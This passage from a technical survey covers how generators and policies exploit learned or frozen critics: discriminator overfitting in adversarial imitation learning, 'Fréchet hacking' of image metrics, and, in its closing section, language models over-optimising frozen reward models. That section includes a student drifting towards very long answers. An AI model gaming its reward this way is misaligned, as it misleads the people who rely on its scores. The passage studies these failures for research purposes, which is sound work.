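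Chow and colleagues then trained a second model for ten times as long on a fifth as many examples, expecting it to overfit. The attack identified only 11 percent of its training examples, which they describe as even worse. But training examples made up only 10 percent of the candidates this time, so both this result and the previous one are close to chance. Long training on little data evidently does not always produce a discriminator whose scores reveal which examples it was trained on.

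## Discriminators that judge by irrelevant features in imitation learning

In robotics, a discriminator may recognise its training examples by a feature that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a person steers a robot arm through 100 demonstrations of lifting a red block. If the room was brighter during the demonstrations than during the robot's own attempts, or a blue block lay to the left only in the demonstrations, the discriminator can use that difference to tell the two apart. The robot then gets a low score however well it lifts the red block.

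### One round of adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, starts from an expert's recorded pairs of situation and action. A situation might be the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, usually a simulator, and the program records its pairs.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. D is now its estimate of the probability that a pair comes from the expert.
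3. The program converts D into a reward for each step the policy took, usually −ln(1 − D).
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy. Ho and Ermon limited the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, because the gradient estimates are noisy.

(Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that a pair comes from the policy.)

The fourth step credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so an action that looks expert but tips the robot towards a fall gets less credit, because the fall will not look expert.

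### What cloning needs and where it fails

Behavioural cloning uses a fixed loss, typically the negative log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. It needs recorded situations and actions but no simulator and no practice. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that on most standard simulated tasks GAIL needs as few as 200 recorded expert steps but up to 25 million steps in the environment. It reduces the environment steps about tenfold by reusing stored experience. Adversarial imitation can work without the expert's actions if the discriminator is given only situations.

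The usual benchmarks somewhat favour GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only every 20th step of each demonstration, which makes imitation harder, and they note that behavioural cloning is competitive when trained on full demonstrations.

More data does not necessarily fix cloning's compounding errors. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) cloned a program that plays Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. Increasing the recordings from 80,000 steps to 5 million raised the share of the variation in the expert's actions that the clone could predict on unseen recordings (R²) from 0.44 to 0.67. But in play, the clone's goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode below the expert's. The extra recordings improved its predictions in situations the expert visits, but probably did little for the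 situations its own mistakes create.

### How irrelevant features take over

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why GAIL's discriminator tends to get worse as the policy gets better. At first the discriminator can recognize the robot by its clumsy movements. As the robot improves, its movements become harder to tell apart from the expert's, and the discriminator can reduce its loss further only by using other differences.

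The density ratio makes this exact in a simple case. Let r stand for the relevant features and z for the irrelevant ones, and suppose that the two vary independently. The ideal discriminator's logit is then

log(p(r)/q(r)) + log(p(z)/q(z)),

where p is the density in the demonstrations and q the density in the policy's attempts. Practice shrinks the first term towards zero. It can't shrink the second if z is the lighting or the starting position of a block. An image generator controls every pixel, so it can at least try to remove any difference the discriminator finds.

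Even if the second term lowers every score equally, it shrinks the gain in reward from better movement, because the usual reward, −ln(1 − D), flattens out as D approaches zero. Suppose a better movement raises the logit by 1. If the logit goes from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0.69 to 1.31. If the background subtracts 5, the logit goes from −5 to −4 and the reward rises only from 0.007 to 0.018, about a fiftieth as much.

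### The TRAIL experiments

Żołna and colleagues' remedy, TRAIL, uses frames in which nothing relevant has happened yet. In the first 10 frames of an episode the arm has barely moved, so any feature that separates the demonstrations' early frames from the robot's must be irrelevant. Let G be the discriminator's usual objective, which is high when it classifies well. The TRAIL discriminator maximises

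G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames),

and the second term applies only while its accuracy on the early frames is at least 50 percent. The subtraction makes the discriminator unlearn whatever it was using to separate them. Without the 50 percent condition, it could gain by labelling the early frames backwards.

TRAIL also ends an attempt early if the discriminator's score stays above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps most successful behaviour out of the discriminator's negative examples, so a lifted block remains a sign of the expert. Żołna and colleagues gave one version of GAIL the same early stopping, so that version differs from TRAIL only in lacking the constraint.

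The methods were tested on simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the robot scores one point for each step in which the task is complete, so the scores are not success rates. A robot that takes 40 steps to lift the block and then holds it up scores 160. The table gives the approximate best score each method reached within 12 hours of training on lifting a red block. Augmentation here means random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and colour.

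| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL with early stopping, no augmentation | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, no augmentation | 165 | 10 |

Adding two blocks that play no part in the task cut GAIL's score from 165 to 30, because its discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this by starting the robot's training attempts from those same positions, after which GAIL did much better. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations, which GAIL's discriminator scored below 0.5, though it scored the old ones close to 1. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about the same.

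General remedies for overfitting can't fully solve this problem, because the discriminator must detect the red block's position and so can also detect the other blocks. TRAIL's constraint was not enough by itself either. Without augmentation, TRAIL scored only 10 with the extra blocks.

TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on all four further tests without planted distractions (lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block). Plain GAIL failed, and GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on all four. Cloning partly solved only the lifting task, though the extra blocks hardly affected cloning. Cloning can still rely on irrelevant features. *What Matters, When?*, a 2026 study of visual imitation policies, cites work in which ACT, a policy trained without a discriminator, exploited irrelevant objects in the scene.

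A separate test showed that a good result on an easy task may owe little to the discriminator. Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every robot frame 0, so the reward contained no information about how well the robot was doing. On the plain lifting task, the policy still reached about half of TRAIL's score because the experience it learned from included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5.

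TRAIL depends on someone knowing where to find frames that contain no task behaviour. Early frames show differences in colour, lighting and starting positions, but not an irrelevant difference that appears only later, such as a habit of pausing halfway. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable frames may be impossible to collect for some tasks where the irrelevant differences change over time.

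### Penalising features that vary between settings

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to remove irrelevant features without such frames. They assume the data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators. A feature that truly marks expert behaviour should be equally reliable in all of them, while an irrelevant feature's reliability may vary between them.

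Their penalty multiplies each logit s by a number w and measures how fast the cross-entropy loss would change if w moved away from 1. That rate is

average of s × (D − y),

where y is 1 for the expert's pairs and 0 for the policy's. The discriminator's loss then includes λ times the square of the rate.

Suppose that bright frames come from the expert 90 percent of the time in one laboratory and 60 percent in another, and that dark frames come from the expert 10 and 40 percent of the time. A discriminator that uses only brightness and trains equally on both laboratories will give bright frames a D of 0.75, which is a logit of 1.1. The rate is 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.90), or about −0.16, in the first laboratory and +0.16 in the second. Both rates add to the penalty because they are squared. The discriminator can avoid this penalty by ignoring brightness. A feature that is 75 percent reliable in both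 laboratories adds no penalty. Ovinnikov and Buhmann argue that nobody has to specify the settings explicitly, but in this example the two rates cancel and the penalty disappears if the program pools the data before squaring.

The test results are mixed. In a simple navigation task, ten experts reached their goals through different intermediate points. In Ovinnikov and Buhmann's results, the average score was better with the penalty in only 16 of 32 comparisons, the number expected by chance, although they report a consistent benefit.

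On four simulated walking and running robots, the penalty raised the average score in all 16 comparisons with unpenalised training. For a four-legged robot, GAIL's score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. But scores often varied widely between runs, and a gradient penalty did better in one case. The results are reasonable evidence that the penalty helps training, but not that it helps by removing irrelevant features, because these tasks used no images and had no planted irrelevant feature.

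### How the reward formula biases behaviour

A discriminator can influence behaviour even if it has learned nothing. If D outputs 0.5 for every pair, the total undiscounted reward depends only on the reward formula and the length of the episode.

| Reward formula | Per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.69 | 6.9 | 69 | Long episodes |
| ln D | −0.69 | −6.9 | −69 | Ending early |
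| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The first formula never gives a negative reward, so a policy always loses potential reward by ending an episode. The second never gives a positive reward, so ending the episode always prevents further penalties. Both biases arise because most implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the episode ends.

Kostrikov and colleagues tried the first formula, with D fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed cloning. So on a task that rewards staying upright, part of a good score may come from the formula rather than from imitation.

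The same formula does harm when the expert finishes quickly, even with an ideal discriminator. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal. The ideal D for this policy is 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, zero for the move back and 2/3 for the final move. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 percent, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. On two tasks in which a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, a policy trained with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

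Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's behaviour, so the third formula gives mostly negative rewards and the policy learns to end episodes early, even though the formula looks neutral. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial "absorbing" state after every episode. The discriminator scores it like any other state, so ending an episode gives a learned reward instead of an automatic zero. With this change, their method learned both arm tasks.

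The problem still arises in current robots. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained a full-size humanoid that ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. They made its discriminator reward non-negative because the policy otherwise learned to end episodes early. Before weighting, their formula gives a reward of 0.63 per step for a neutral score of zero. This still biases the policy, but towards longer episodes, which suits a robot that should stay on its feet.

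### Which design choices mattered

Orsini and colleagues ran the broadest test of these choices, training more than 500,000 policies on ten simulated tasks. They varied over 50 settings together, so their conclusions depend less on one combination of settings happening to work well. On the five tasks where better behaviour makes episodes last longer, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without the absorbing state, but adding that state removed the advantage.

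Rescaling the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Regularising the discriminator made little difference on the four easiest tasks but helped on harder ones. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's output can change when its input changes, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, standard remedies for overfitting in classifiers, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training.

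The source of the demonstrations also changed the results. Orsini and colleagues compared human demonstrations with demonstrations from trained policies on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. With human demonstrations, the discriminator needed more regularization and worked better as a smaller network. It also worked better without actions as input, whereas actions usually helped with demonstrations from policies.

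They suspect that episode length is the reason. People stopped when they finished, but the policy always had to act for 200 steps, so it could not match both their movements and their speed. Speed was then an irrelevant difference that training could not remove. The comparison covers only two tasks with human recordings and none with camera images, so it does not test the fault that TRAIL addresses. But it casts doubt on the common practice of testing imitation methods only on recordings of trained policies.

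### Adversarial imitation on recent robots

Discriminators are still regularly used for humanoid movement, mostly through adversarial motion priors (AMP). *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes a discriminator that compares short stretches of movement with reference recordings and whose output becomes a style reward. Developers usually add a hand-written reward for the task, such as keeping to a commanded speed. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) calls adversarial losses very successful in character animation but hard to optimise on large datasets.

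These discriminators can also fail because they lack a relevant input. In an experiment with the sprinting humanoid, Huang and colleagues trained one discriminator on recordings of standing, turning on the spot, walking and running, but did not give it the intended skill as an input. The discriminator therefore scored standing still as highly as turning. When told to turn at 0.6 radians a second, the robot turned at 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97 percent of the time. With a separate discriminator for each skill, the robot turned at 0.59. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) also uses separate discriminators, one for each of the four directions the robot can dodge.

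Some recent failures are hard to attribute to irrelevant features. Sohm and colleagues also trained GAIL on Klask, and its policy mostly hovered near the centre of the board. The expert's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres a second, while the policy's were at the limit of 1.0 on 99.65 percent of steps, so Sohm and colleagues suspect the discriminator distinguished the two by speed alone. But the discriminator was only 55 to 60 percent accurate, and one that fully exploited this difference would almost always be right.

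*TAD* shows the same difficulty in a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated arm. Its first discriminator received both states and actions, and it soon separated the teacher's recordings from the student's with 99.8 percent accuracy. The student's success rate was 25.4 percent, no better than the 26.2 percent it started with. Restricting the discriminator to the arm's eight joint positions left success at 26.2 percent. Success reached 68.8 percent only when the student's learning rate was also 25 times higher, and further training with more updates per batch raised it to 76.6 percent. A method that used the teacher's own probabilities had also barely raised success at the low rate, so slow learning was probably at least part of the original problem.

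The restricted discriminator's input did not show the object that the arm was supposed to put on a plate. In one recorded episode, an earlier version of the student put the object on the plate and then took it off. The best version succeeded at some point in 76.6 percent of episodes, but the object was on the plate at the end of only 58.6 percent.

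## Optimising a frozen image-feature metric

A frozen metric cannot memorise new examples or start relying on new irrelevant features while a generator trains. But its existing errors also remain, so the generator can learn to exploit them throughout training. The Fréchet distance is one such metric. For years researchers used it mainly to evaluate image generators, but in 2026 they began to train large generators on it directly.

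### The formula and what it leaves out

A frozen network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. FID uses 2,048 features from the second-to-last layer of Inception-v3. The average of each feature over the real images gives a list μ_r, and the average over the generated images gives μ_g. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The distance is

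FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the averages. In the second, Tr (the trace) adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, so the traces of Σ_r and Σ_g are the total variance of the features in each set. The part with the square root subtracts the variation that the two sets share, which leaves zero only if the two matrices are equal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

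FD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. In general, FD is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances.

Take the target of +1 or −1 again, with the value itself as the only feature. The target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that always outputs 0 matches the mean but has no spread, so its distance is 1. FD therefore penalises the averaging that squared error rewards. But a generator that draws from a standard normal distribution has a distance of 0, although it almost never outputs +1 or −1.

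*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for such mismatches in any number of dimensions. It places two points on each principal axis of the data, one on either side of the mean, with every point at the same distance from the mean. Each axis gets probability in proportion to its variance. For two uncorrelated features with variances 3 and 1, the points lie 2 units from the mean. The two on the first axis have a probability of 3/8 each, and the two on the second have 1/8 each. These four points have exactly the same mean and covariance as the original data. For Inception's 2,048 features, 4,096 points are enough.

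In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 random-noise images until their Inception means and covariances approached those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out photographs. The photographs scored badly partly because 512 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, and standard evaluations use 50,000.

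### The bias of Inception features

The features also have blind spots, because Inception learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include seat belts and bow ties but not people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) calculated that the parts of generated portraits with the most influence on FID were mostly outside the face, in areas that Inception matched to one of its categories.

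They then lowered FID without altering any images. They generated 250,000 images, gave each a weight, adjusted the weights to reduce FID, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 on places. The selected images showed no clear improvement, although reductions that large should be obvious. Images with visible flaws were about as common among those with the highest weights as among those with the lowest. The researchers also measured the distance with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet's categories. That distance fell by only 4 percent on faces and 11 percent on places.

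The same bias can distort ordinary comparisons between generators. Projected FastGAN, an image generator whose discriminator uses features pretrained on ImageNet, achieved about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2. But its faces were visibly more distorted, and StyleGAN2 scored better with human raters and on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that information about ImageNet's categories reached the generator through the discriminator. For the same reason, they advise caution when using FID to evaluate generators trained with the pretrained discriminators of Kumari and colleagues. They still consider FID reliable for detecting failed training runs and tracking the progress of a single run.

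*TRIG* (2026) cites work on weaknesses unrelated to categories, showing that the way a program resizes or compresses images changes their Inception features, and that FID's bias on finite samples depends on the generator.

FID also depends on which real images are used as the reference. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a model of human preferences. FID also improved when the reference images were all faces, but it worsened on three varied collections, where it tracked the variety of the outputs more closely than their quality. The pattern still depended on the dataset when FID was computed with DINOv2's features, so replacing Inception does not remove the problem. The study covers only six datasets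 and one generator, and it measures quality with a learned model.

### Making the distance trainable

Every step of the formula is smooth, so a generator can be trained on its gradient. The obstacle was that a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, and backpropagating through that many at every update would require far too much memory and computation. Typical training batches have 64 to 1,024 images. When there are fewer images than features, the estimated covariance shows no variation in some directions, however varied the generator's output really is.

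Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by using many images for the statistics and few for the gradient. Each update of their method, FD-loss, has four steps:

1. The generator makes 1,024 images, and the frozen network extracts their features.
2. The program adds these features to a queue from recent batches and drops the oldest.
3. It calculates the mean and covariance of the whole queue, and their distance from the stored mean and covariance of the real images.
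4. It treats the older features as constants and passes the gradient only through the new images.

With a queue of 50,000, about 2 percent of the features carry gradients. A second version replaces the queue with running averages of the features and of their pairwise products, and computes the covariance from them. Each new batch typically makes up 0.1 percent of each average.

The program calculates the means and covariances of the real photographs' features once, in advance, and the loss uses no other information about the photographs. The loss therefore never compares a generated image with a particular photograph, and there is no discriminator to memorise the photographs.

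Yang and colleagues started from generators that others had trained, including the smallest version of pMF, which makes each image in a single pass and had an FID of 3.31. Training on the statistics of one batch at a time worsened its FID to 3.84. A queue of 5,000 improved it to 1.05 and a queue of 50,000 to 0.89, but with 500,000 it rose to 1.22 because much of the queue came from outdated versions of the generator. Running averages gave the best result, 0.81.

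FD-loss can also turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT-L normally needs 200 passes per image and scores 2.59. Limited to one pass, it scored 291.59. After training with FD-loss on Inception's features, it scored 0.77 in one pass. This training used no teacher model or discriminator.

Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, evaluated FD-loss with a measure other than Fréchet distance. They generated liver scans, trained a second network on them to outline tumours, and tested that network on real scans. Its overlap with the true outlines scored 46.9 out of 100 with ordinary generated scans and 52.3 after FD-loss training with features from a network trained on abdominal scans. With Inception's features it scored 44.5, worse than without FD-loss. Both terms of the Fréchet distance formula were needed, since matching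 the means alone gave 27.3 and the covariances alone 41.7. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the scores came from 15 patients and they report the best of four feature networks.

### Scoring better than real photographs

The largest generators that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception's features reached an FID of 0.72 with one pass per image, while 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68. Both figures are distances from the training set. A fresh sample of photographs never has exactly the training set's feature means and covariances, whereas FD-loss trains the generator to match them. A score below 1.68 shows that the generator matches these statistics more closely than the validation photographs do, but not that its images look more real.

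In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people compared two grids of nine images and chose the one with higher visual fidelity. They preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the originals in all three families tested, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator. The generators in this study had trained on features from three networks, so the study does not show how people would rate the ones that reached 0.72 on Inception alone.

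To get a broader measure, Yang and colleagues divide each distance by the distance that real validation photographs receive from the same network:

FDr = FD(generated, training set) / FD(validation, training set).

The division is necessary because raw distances differ in scale between networks. Validation photographs score 0.04 with MAE, a network that learned by filling in missing parts of images, and 56.87 with ConvNeXt. After the division, these photographs score 1 with every network. Yang and colleagues then average the ratios over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2, which learned from images and captions as CLIP did. The table gives results for the smallest pMF generator, and none of the generators in it was trained on CLIP's features.

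| Features used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID but cut the CLIP ratio by more than half. Yang and colleagues judged that the generators trained on the newer networks produced objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID did, so selecting by FID alone would have discarded the generators with better object structure.

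The six-network ratio is only partly a held-out measure, because three of its networks also supplied the training objective for the best generators. The largest pMF generator, trained on those three, has a ratio of 1.89, which seems close to the 1.00 of real photographs. Its ratios are 0.46 for Inception and 0.35 for MAE, which were both used in training, but 5.77 for CLIP, which was not. The average over the three networks not used in training is 2.69, compared with 6.09 before FD-loss. The generator clearly improved on these networks too, but they also account for much of its remaining gap from real photographs. All six ratios use the same formula, which compares only means and covariances.

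### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD* for lowering a Fréchet distance while image quality, or the distance measured with other networks, stagnates or gets worse. In their simplest demonstration, they froze the smallest pMF generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, optimising only Inception FID. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left visible high-frequency artefacts.

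The exploitation also occurs in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained the smallest JiT generator on Inception's features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4 percent, while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5 percent. CLIP also has errors, so this alone does not prove that the images got worse.

Yang and colleagues found clearer evidence in a deliberate stress test, in which they raised the learning rate a hundredfold and optimised Inception-based scores. These included the Inception Score, which is based on the network's category predictions, with higher scores being better. It reached 660, against 232 for real photographs, and FID was 2.09, better than the original generator's 3.31. However, the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-network ratio rose to 50.66. Generators that exploit a model of human preferences fail in much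 the same way.

An attacker who can edit pixels directly can lower the distance without visibly changing the images. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one image and altered each slightly to bring its Inception features close to one of the 4,096 points in their recipe. The copies still looked identical, and the changes were too small to notice until the researchers magnified them a hundredfold. Yet the set's FID fell to 11.2 percent of its original value. Its MMD, which compares the average similarity of images within and between the two sets, fell to 12.2 percent.

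Their own metric, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), kept 31.1 percent. MIND projects the features onto a random direction, which reduces each image to one number. It then sorts the numbers for the real and generated images separately, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for up to 1,000 directions and multiplies the overall average by a constant that puts it on about the same scale as FID.

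Sorting compares whole distributions instead of only their means and variances. In the earlier example, the standard normal generator has a Fréchet distance of 0 from the target of +1 or −1. Sorting pairs its negative outputs with −1 and its positive outputs with +1, which gives an average squared difference of about 0.40. With unlimited images and directions, MIND is zero only if the two sets of features have the same distribution. It also gives stable results with 5,000 images, a tenth of the usual number for FID.

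However, MIND normally uses Inception's features too, so it cannot detect anything those features don't capture. Invisible changes lowered its value by more than two thirds, which is a serious weakness, especially since the attack targeted means and covariances. An attack targeting MIND itself would probably lower it further.

### Adding a feature network that keeps learning

Changing the formula does not fix the features, and adding more frozen networks only gives the generator a longer list of fixed targets. Gao and colleagues therefore add a network whose features change during training. Their method, Adversarial Fréchet Distance (AdvFD), minimises

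generator's loss = FD on frozen features + λ × FD on trainable features.

The frozen features come from SigLIP, MAE and Inception. The trainable network starts as a copy of Inception. As in a GAN, training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the loss and updating the trainable network to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images. If the generator has learned to produce images with a flaw that the frozen networks don't detect, the trainable network can develop features that detect it.

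This method combines frozen feature networks with a co-trained one. The co-trained network learns only which features to measure, rather than scoring individual images as an ordinary discriminator does. The Fréchet formula still compares the features.

Without a further constraint, the trainable network could increase the distance just by scaling up its features, since multiplying every feature by c multiplies the distance by c². For example, if one feature has a mean of 5 on real images and 6 on generated ones, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, the distance is 1. If the network multiplies the feature by 10, the means become 50 and 60 and the distance becomes 100, though the images are no easier to tell apart. A Wasserstein critic could increase its objective in the same way, and a limit on its slope prevents this.

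AdvFD closes it by whitening. Before calculating the distance, the program transforms the features so that those of the real images have a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation with each other:

whitened feature = (feature − μ_r) Σ_r^(−½).

In the example, whitening subtracts the real mean and divides by the real standard deviation. The generated mean becomes (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 with the original feature and (60 − 50)/20 = 0.5 with the enlarged one, so the distance is 0.25 either way. Whitening also cancels any reversible shift, stretch or mixing of the features. To increase the distance, the network has to change what its features respond to.

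The cancellation is only approximate because the program adds 0.001 to the variances to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and because it takes the real statistics from running averages, which lag slightly behind the network. The features still grow somewhat, but far less than without whitening.

The table compares AdvFD with FD-loss on the same three frozen networks. The last column averages the ratios for the networks not used in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP).

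| Generator and method | FID | Six-network ratio | Ratio on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B, AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L, FD-loss | 0.77 | 3.24 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L, AdvFD | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H, FD-loss | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H, AdvFD | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H, AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

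The scores in the last column improved by 29 to 41 percent on the JiT generators but by only 7 percent on pMF-H. JiT had to learn to make images in a single pass, which pMF could already do, so FD-loss may have left more errors in JiT's images for the trainable network to detect.

Gao and colleagues tested the parts of the method on JiT-B. Without whitening, FID rose to 10.69 and the images degraded severely. Whitening only the frozen features gave an FID of 13.49. When they kept the additional network but froze it, FID was 1.62 and the six-network ratio was 11.02, both worse than with FD-loss alone. The benefit therefore came from training the additional network rather than from having a fourth set of features.

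A copy of Inception also worked better as the trainable network than SigLIP or MAE did, although Inception's frozen features are easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues attribute this weakness to freezing the network rather than to Inception's design. A trainable network may learn to detect flaws that it failed to detect earlier in training.

An ordinary discriminator was less effective. Adding PatchGAN, which judges small patches of an image, lowered FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but worsened the ratio on the other networks from 8.45 to 8.90. A distillation method with its own co-trained critic improved that ratio to 6.75 but raised FID to 1.77.

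Updating and whitening the extra features lengthens training but doesn't slow the finished generator. Gao and colleagues gave FD-loss the same training time to check whether the extra time explained the gains. Its ratio on the other networks worsened slightly, from 8.45 to 8.63, and its FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71, which rules out longer training as the explanation. However, this result isn't a clear case of Fréchet hacking, because FID was part of the objective and should have kept falling.

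The strength of the adversarial term also needs tuning. On JiT-B the best weight was 0.10, and doubling it raised the six-network ratio from 3.92 to 5.46. Gao and colleagues compared these settings partly by the ratio on the other networks, so that measure was not fully held out on JiT-B. The larger JiT generators improved even more with the same settings, so selection probably doesn't explain the result. All the tests used ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels, and the evidence that the generated images look better is limited to Fréchet distances and samples, without human ratings.

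## Exploiting frozen reward models and language-model judges

A frozen reward model scores each answer separately, so a policy can exploit it with a single answer, whereas Fréchet hacking manipulates the statistics of thousands of images. Developers train the reward model on answers from an earlier model. During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers gradually stop resembling those examples, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Some will be too high, and the policy learns to repeat the answers that received them.

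Simply choosing the highest-scoring answer has a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers from a language model, a small reward model scored a sponge highest. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The small model's score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a much larger reward model, used as the reference, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The reference also makes mistakes, as it scored the small model's choice from 30,000 answers, one about a pothole, above the sponge.

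### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding out when optimisation starts to do harm requires many measurements of quality, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they froze each proxy, optimised a language model against it and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

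They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, so no parameters change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. For both methods, let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, set to zero at the start, closely followed

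best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β) = 1. This distance is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The gold score falls to 0.75 at d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, and to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers, where the proxy's choice is no better than a random answer. The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

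The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. Reinforcement learning also requires a much larger d for the same gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

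Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When the proxy's score rises by one point, the expected gold score rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of each point gained on the proxy is a real improvement, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. When the gold score does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The student that Chi and colleagues trained against a frozen discriminator also drifted towards very long answers.

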